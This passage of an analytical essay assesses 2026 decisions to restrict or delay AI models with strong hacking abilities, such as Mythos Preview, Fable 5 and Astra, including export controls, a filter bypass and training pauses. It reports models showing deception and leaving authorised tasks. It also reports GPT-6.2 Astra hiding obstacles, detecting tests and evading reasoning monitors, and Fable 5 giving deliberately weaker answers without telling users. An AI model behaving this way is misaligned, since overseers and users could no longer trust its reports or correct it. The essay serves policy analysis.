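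| Who got access first | A few journalists, then research partners | More than 50 organisations, mostly ones that build or protect software |
| Commercial interest | Publicity, but OpenAI was not yet selling access to its models | Publicity, paying partners and a future public product |
| What full release would have meant | Publishing the weights for good | Hosted access that Anthropic could withdraw |
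| Condition for wider release | None at first | Safeguards against the most dangerous outputs |

The evidence for withholding Mythos Preview was much stronger than it had been for GPT-2. The Electronic Frontier Foundation objected to withholding GPT-2 on the grounds that nobody could fix the problem in the meantime. That objection does not apply to Mythos Preview, because software makers can fix flaws. The waiting period gave them time to do so, and the reason to wait ended for each flaw once it was fixed.

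Anthropic also had more to gain commercially than OpenAI had in 2019. It was preparing to sell models of this class, and a reputation for alarming ability could help sell them. A shortage of computing power may also have contributed. Anthropic later said it was rationing the public version on subscription plans because its capacity was limited.

Neither company expected to keep its lead for long. Mythos Preview's ability to hack came from general progress in coding, reasoning and working independently, not from training specifically for hacking. Every leading developer was pursuing the same progress, so Anthropic could hope at most to gain time by holding the model back.

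### GPT-2 as an argument against caution

The Batch, a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, wrote in *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* that Anthropic's approach came from "OpenAI's early playbook". The article pointed out that people had welcomed GPT-3 enthusiastically and that society had adjusted to the faults of later language models. It said Anthropic's caution might be justified but had elements of a publicity stunt. OpenAI's Sam Altman called the approach "fear-based marketing", but by September OpenAI was limiting access to a model's hacking abilities.

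An opinion piece on RubicOnline (2026) argued more directly from the fact that OpenAI had released the full GPT-2 without the feared apocalypse. To the writer, GPT-2 now seemed about as threatening as a phone's autocomplete. The writer accepted that Mythos was far more capable, but doubted that its abilities were as exclusive as Anthropic suggested.

Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, noted in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that some of the people who wrote the GPT-2 announcement, including Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, now worked at Anthropic. He accused them of repeating an old routine. Anthropic had by then released a version of Mythos to the public, which he took as a sign that the company had played the media. But Anthropic had said in April that it hoped to release such models once it had safeguards. A sincere company would have done the same, so the later release is weak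 evidence about Anthropic's motive.

The software developer Simon Willison also saw the publicity value of calling a model too dangerous to release, but he expected the caution to be warranted this time. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary* (Willison, 2026), he describes checking one of Anthropic's claims himself. He found a recent fix in the public code of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and confirmed that the surrounding code was 27 years old.

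Willison also quoted maintainers of widely used software, including Greg Kroah-Hartman, who works on the Linux kernel. Kroah-Hartman said that AI-written reports of flaws had been mostly worthless until about a month earlier, when they suddenly became good. This supports the view that AI was changing computer security, but it is weaker evidence for restricting Mythos Preview in particular, because many of those reports probably came from publicly available models.

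The comparison with GPT-2 is a fair warning about publicity but poor evidence about danger, because GPT-2 could not break into computer systems. The Batch's point about society adjusting also partly supports Anthropic, because people took several years to adjust to machine-written text, and the restriction on Mythos Preview was meant to give software makers time to adjust.

### The SATAN scare and Anthropic's own comparisons

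In a June essay, Louis Anslow compared Mythos with SATAN, a program that Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released in April 1995. SATAN scanned a computer network and listed its known weaknesses. One security expert said that publishing it was "like distributing high-powered rocket launchers throughout the world". People downloaded more than 10,000 copies within weeks, and the internet survived. Anslow asked whether the same lesson applied to Mythos, and regretted that most network administrators could not use the model.

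SATAN is a more informative precedent than GPT-2 in one respect. It was released to everyone at once, so caution can't explain why the predicted disaster didn't happen. But the outcome was not entirely harmless. Vandals defaced the CIA's website in 1996, and an audit that Farmer ran with SATAN that year found thousands of sites with unfixed flaws, though neither fact shows how much damage SATAN itself caused.

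Maier (2026), in *Before Mythos There Was SATAN*, retells Anslow's essay and argues that SATAN and Mythos are too different for the essay's lesson to carry over. SATAN was essentially a checklist, while Mythos finds flaws that nobody has catalogued and writes exploits for them. An administrator who ran SATAN could often fix the problems it listed that day. In April, software makers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws Mythos Preview had found, so a full release then would have started a race between them and attackers.

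Maier also points out that Farmer and Venema could not take SATAN back, whereas Anthropic can watch how people use Mythos and cut off their access. That makes a hosted release safer than SATAN's, but it also leaves a private company to decide which defenders get help.

Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic chose other precedents. They compared Mythos with fuzzers, programs that look for flaws by feeding software huge numbers of random inputs. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but they later became an essential tool for defenders. The researchers also mentioned cryptographers who had begun work on a replacement for SHA-2, a widely used security standard, even though nobody had broken it.

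Neither example gives much support to restricted access. The cryptographers prepared early but withheld nothing, and fuzzers helped defenders without an equivalent of Project Glasswing. The examples better support starting defensive work before an attack and expecting the long-term balance to favour defenders. The case for restricting Mythos Preview rested on the months before any such long-term balance, when many flaws were still unpatched.

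Anthropic's April announcements did not cite GPT-2 as a reason for the decision. Observers drew the comparison, but some influence is plausible because Clark worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Fable 5 and the condition for wider release

On 9 June, 63 days after it announced Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. This time the company cited its earlier decision, in April, to limit Mythos Preview. It repeated its hope of offering such abilities to everyone once its safeguards were strong enough, and said that they now were.

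The April decision had therefore become a precedent within Anthropic, but one that allowed release under certain conditions. Most hacking questions put to Fable 5 would go to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the filters on hacking, went only to Project Glasswing members. By then Anthropic had announced that it would expand the project to about 150 more organisations.

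Anthropic had to judge for itself whether it had met the condition, which contained no numbers. Outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak without finding one, but the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic accepted that it probably could not prevent every universal jailbreak, so it aimed to make them slow and expensive enough to catch before anyone used them widely.

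The Batch was more sympathetic in *Behold Mythos!* than it had been in April, calling the split between a filtered public model and a restricted one reasonable while security teams continued their work. But it objected to another restriction, under which Fable 5 at first gave deliberately weaker answers to users who asked for help building advanced AI, without telling them. After sharp criticism from researchers, Anthropic began to notify users when it limited the model in this way.

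Even so, The Batch wrote that the restriction could hold back Anthropic's competitors. A company has a reason to present a limit on its rivals as a safety measure if it can. The secrecy made this limit especially hard to defend, because users may never notice a deliberately bad answer, whereas they can complain about a refusal.

### The export controls of June 2026

Three days after the release, the US government issued its order barring foreign nationals from both models. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered even Anthropic employees who were not US citizens. Anthropic shut out everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality as they logged in.

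Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the order to a finding by researchers at Amazon, a Project Glasswing partner, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software flaws despite its filters. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

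These tests are good evidence that the bypass itself added little risk, but they do not show how far someone could have developed the method. Anthropic had set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. According to Anthropic, the Amazon researchers got requests within this margin past the filters, but not the dangerous ones.

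The government's letter gave no details of its concern, so there is little reason to think it relied on an earlier release decision. Anthropic was more worried about the precedent the order itself would set. It argued that applying the same standard to every company "would essentially halt all new model deployments". The company supported a government power to block unsafe releases, but wanted a legal process with clear rules.

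Anthropic in effect restored access by training a new filter, which blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. Weaker models would still do what the filter blocked, and Anthropic acknowledged that it would also interrupt harmless coding work more often. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

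The company also promised the government earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, so that officials could test them before release. It began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common way to rate jailbreaks. The draft rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find.

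Such a scale could have helped in June, when the government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the bypass was. But the scale compares a jailbreak with existing tools, so its baseline changes over time, as it does for marginal risk, and the same bypass would score lower as other models improved.

Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, also mentioned that the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. That arrangement resembled Project Glasswing, but the resemblance is not evidence that officials copied it.

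### How a temporary restriction became a standing arrangement

Anthropic kept the two-version approach after the dispute. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a later pair of models. The public can use Fable 5.2, but only vetted security teams and life scientists can use Mythos 5.2. Anthropic attributes the restriction to the risks of making models "as capable as Mythos Preview" generally available. Mythos Preview thus became a standard of comparison for later models, as Opus 4 had for biological safeguards.

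Anthropic also extended the restriction beyond the Mythos models. In its tests, Opus 5.5, which anyone could buy, scored 67.6% on a set of hacking tasks without its safeguards, compared with 61.7% for the restricted Mythos 5.1. On 6 October, Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security teams, covering Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and future models. Customers then had to apply to use the advanced hacking abilities of Opus 5.5.

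This rule is more sensible than restricting a model because its name sounds alarming. It also gives Anthropic less reason to ask whether the restriction is still necessary, because each new model fits into an existing system. Over the same period, the price of the restricted model fell from $25 to $8 per million input tokens (the small pieces of text that models process), so vetted defenders could afford to use it more. Anthropic had turned an emergency programme into a regular business.

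### Astra's paused training and limited release

During OpenAI tests in July 2026, AI agents compromised Hugging Face systems. The next month, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model not involved in the incident.

On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold longer, restarting it on 28 August. During the pause, it isolated its training systems more thoroughly and extended its monitoring.

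The pause was partly a response to harm and partly a precaution. Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that the Hugging Face incident had made the new safeguards more urgent but had not directly prompted them. OpenAI had also committed, in its Preparedness Framework, to pausing development at the Critical threshold. According to Fortune, OpenAI had never before paused parts of its AI development over safety. Axios wrote that the pause might be the first time any leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models because of hacking risks.

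The written policy seems to have mattered more than any earlier release. OpenAI's August account did not cite GPT-2 or Mythos as a reason for the pause. Staff can invoke a rule without first persuading everyone that Astra resembles some earlier model, though they still have to decide whether Astra has reached the threshold.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covered. If staff could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false, they were supposed to pause the activity. A company interested only in publicity could have chosen much less demanding measures, so these are moderate evidence that OpenAI was genuinely worried. However, OpenAI was also recovering from a security incident, which would have justified some of the same measures.

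On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold and judged its safeguards good enough for release. It planned to sell a version with strict limits on hacking. A small group of testers would get the advanced cyber abilities first, followed by more defenders through the Daybreak Blue access programme. Forlini (2026) covered the announcement in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, under a headline about "hacking concerns".

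The result closely resembled Anthropic's arrangement with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both companies sold most of a model's abilities to everyone and reserved the most dangerous ones for people they had vetted. But OpenAI presented its safeguards as a continuation of its own work since February, and the comparison with Mythos is an observer's. OpenAI may have copied Anthropic without saying so, or both companies may have independently found the obvious way to sell a hosted model that is useful to attackers and defenders.

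In April, The Decoder wrote that OpenAI's next release would show whether Anthropic's restraint was becoming an industry norm. By September, there was decent evidence of a shared practice. Two companies are a small sample, but only a few can build such models. It is less clear that either company felt obliged to follow the other, because each could explain its decision by its own tests and policies.

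### GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it, Reuters reported on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

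GPT-6 Astra posed a different kind of problem from Mythos Preview. Limiting a model to trustworthy users helps if the main danger is misuse, but much less if the model itself may deceive them. OpenAI reportedly held Astra back because of the company's own standard, not because of an earlier release decision.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) reported that the model scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. It took fewer improper actions in simulated office work, but in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file. The model's system card, which Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month, also reported more signs that the model detected when OpenAI was testing it. In some tests, the model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

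Those last findings make the similar scores less reassuring, since a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. The comparison also used the last Astra model OpenAI had released, not GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had shelved. That comparison is more useful to customers, but it doesn't show them much about how far OpenAI had to improve on the shelved model. GPT-6.1 Astra also has no record of public use, so later developers can learn from it only what OpenAI chooses to publish.

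### Was the restriction on Mythos Preview needed?

The strongest evidence in favour is the number of unfixed flaws. Under its disclosure policy, Anthropic waits up to 135 days after reporting a flaw to the software maker before publishing the details. For a flaw reported on 7 April, that period would have ended on 20 August, more than ten weeks after the release of Fable 5. The restriction on Mythos Preview alone therefore did not cover the full period. Defenders were also relying on Fable 5's filters to keep attackers from finding the same flaws.

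Giving the model to more defenders would not necessarily have sped up fixes, because people still had to check each report and write and install a fix. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, was already spending hours a day on AI-written reports. A much better measure of Project Glasswing's success than the number of flaws found is how many serious flaws its members had fixed by 9 June, compared with how many they would have fixed without the model.

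Maier describes a report in which Anthropic documented attackers using AI to develop exploits and rebuild malicious software. In some intrusions, attackers went from a single stolen password-like token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. These attacks clearly justified fears about AI and hacking, but if attackers could do this with other models, withholding Mythos Preview from them prevented less additional harm.

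On 12 June, Anthropic said nobody had shown it a worrying jailbreak of Fable 5 that had led to harm. The model had been public for three days, so this is very weak evidence, as are the two quiet months when only vetted organisations had Mythos Preview.

Critics have a better argument when they point to how quickly others caught up. Four days after the April announcement, the security firm AISLE published tests of smaller models on flaws that Anthropic had described. RubicOnline took the results to mean that Mythos Preview's abilities were less exclusive than they seemed. The tests are better evidence that small models can help defenders than that they could replace Mythos Preview, because recognising a known flaw is easier than searching a large program for an unknown one, and building an exploit is harder still.

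OpenAI's August statement about Astra, made 122 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, is a better guide to when a rival reached the same general level. The two companies used different tests, so the true gap could have been shorter or longer. If it was about four months, Anthropic could give defenders a useful but brief head start. That head start would shrink if someone stole the weights of such a model or published a comparable one.

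Willison (2026) reported in April that the UK AI Security Institute's own evaluation supported Anthropic's claim about Claude Mythos Preview's ability. The institute also found that results improved as it spent more on running the model. Wealthy attackers would therefore have gained the most from an early release, and defenders with small budgets most needed Anthropic's free credits.

On 1 December the institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). Both models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network without help in every completed run. The test had no active defenders, the models had their safeguards off, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The result is still striking progress, because in April Mythos Preview was the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network.

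These later results make it harder to argue that Anthropic was worrying about an imaginary ability, though they do not prove that Mythos Preview would have caused a disaster. The two-month delay was a fairly small burden on the public and gave defenders some time to prepare, so the decision looks reasonable even though nobody can say how many attacks it prevented. The case for the delay would have been much weaker if Anthropic had kept the model to itself.

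### Models that companies may never release

By November, some staff at both companies were debating a much stronger precaution, which was to keep future models for internal use only. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to control in tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

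Project Glasswing is a poor precedent for keeping a model internal permanently. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to give outsiders time to fix their software, and it always intended to release models of the same class. If a company keeps a model to itself, outsiders may get no chance to prepare. The company's own staff would still be exposed to a model that might deceive them, and they could use it to build an even more capable one. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and said it might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases.

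The debate also showed how little outsiders know about unreleased models. In December the White House announced a step that might help. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls were due a month later, by 31 January 2027.

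The commitments are voluntary, and their value will depend on what the auditors are allowed to see. An auditor who reads only published policies could not have said much about GPT-6.1 Astra, but one with access to test results for unreleased models could check whether a company had applied its own standard, including when it decided a model was safe enough to release.
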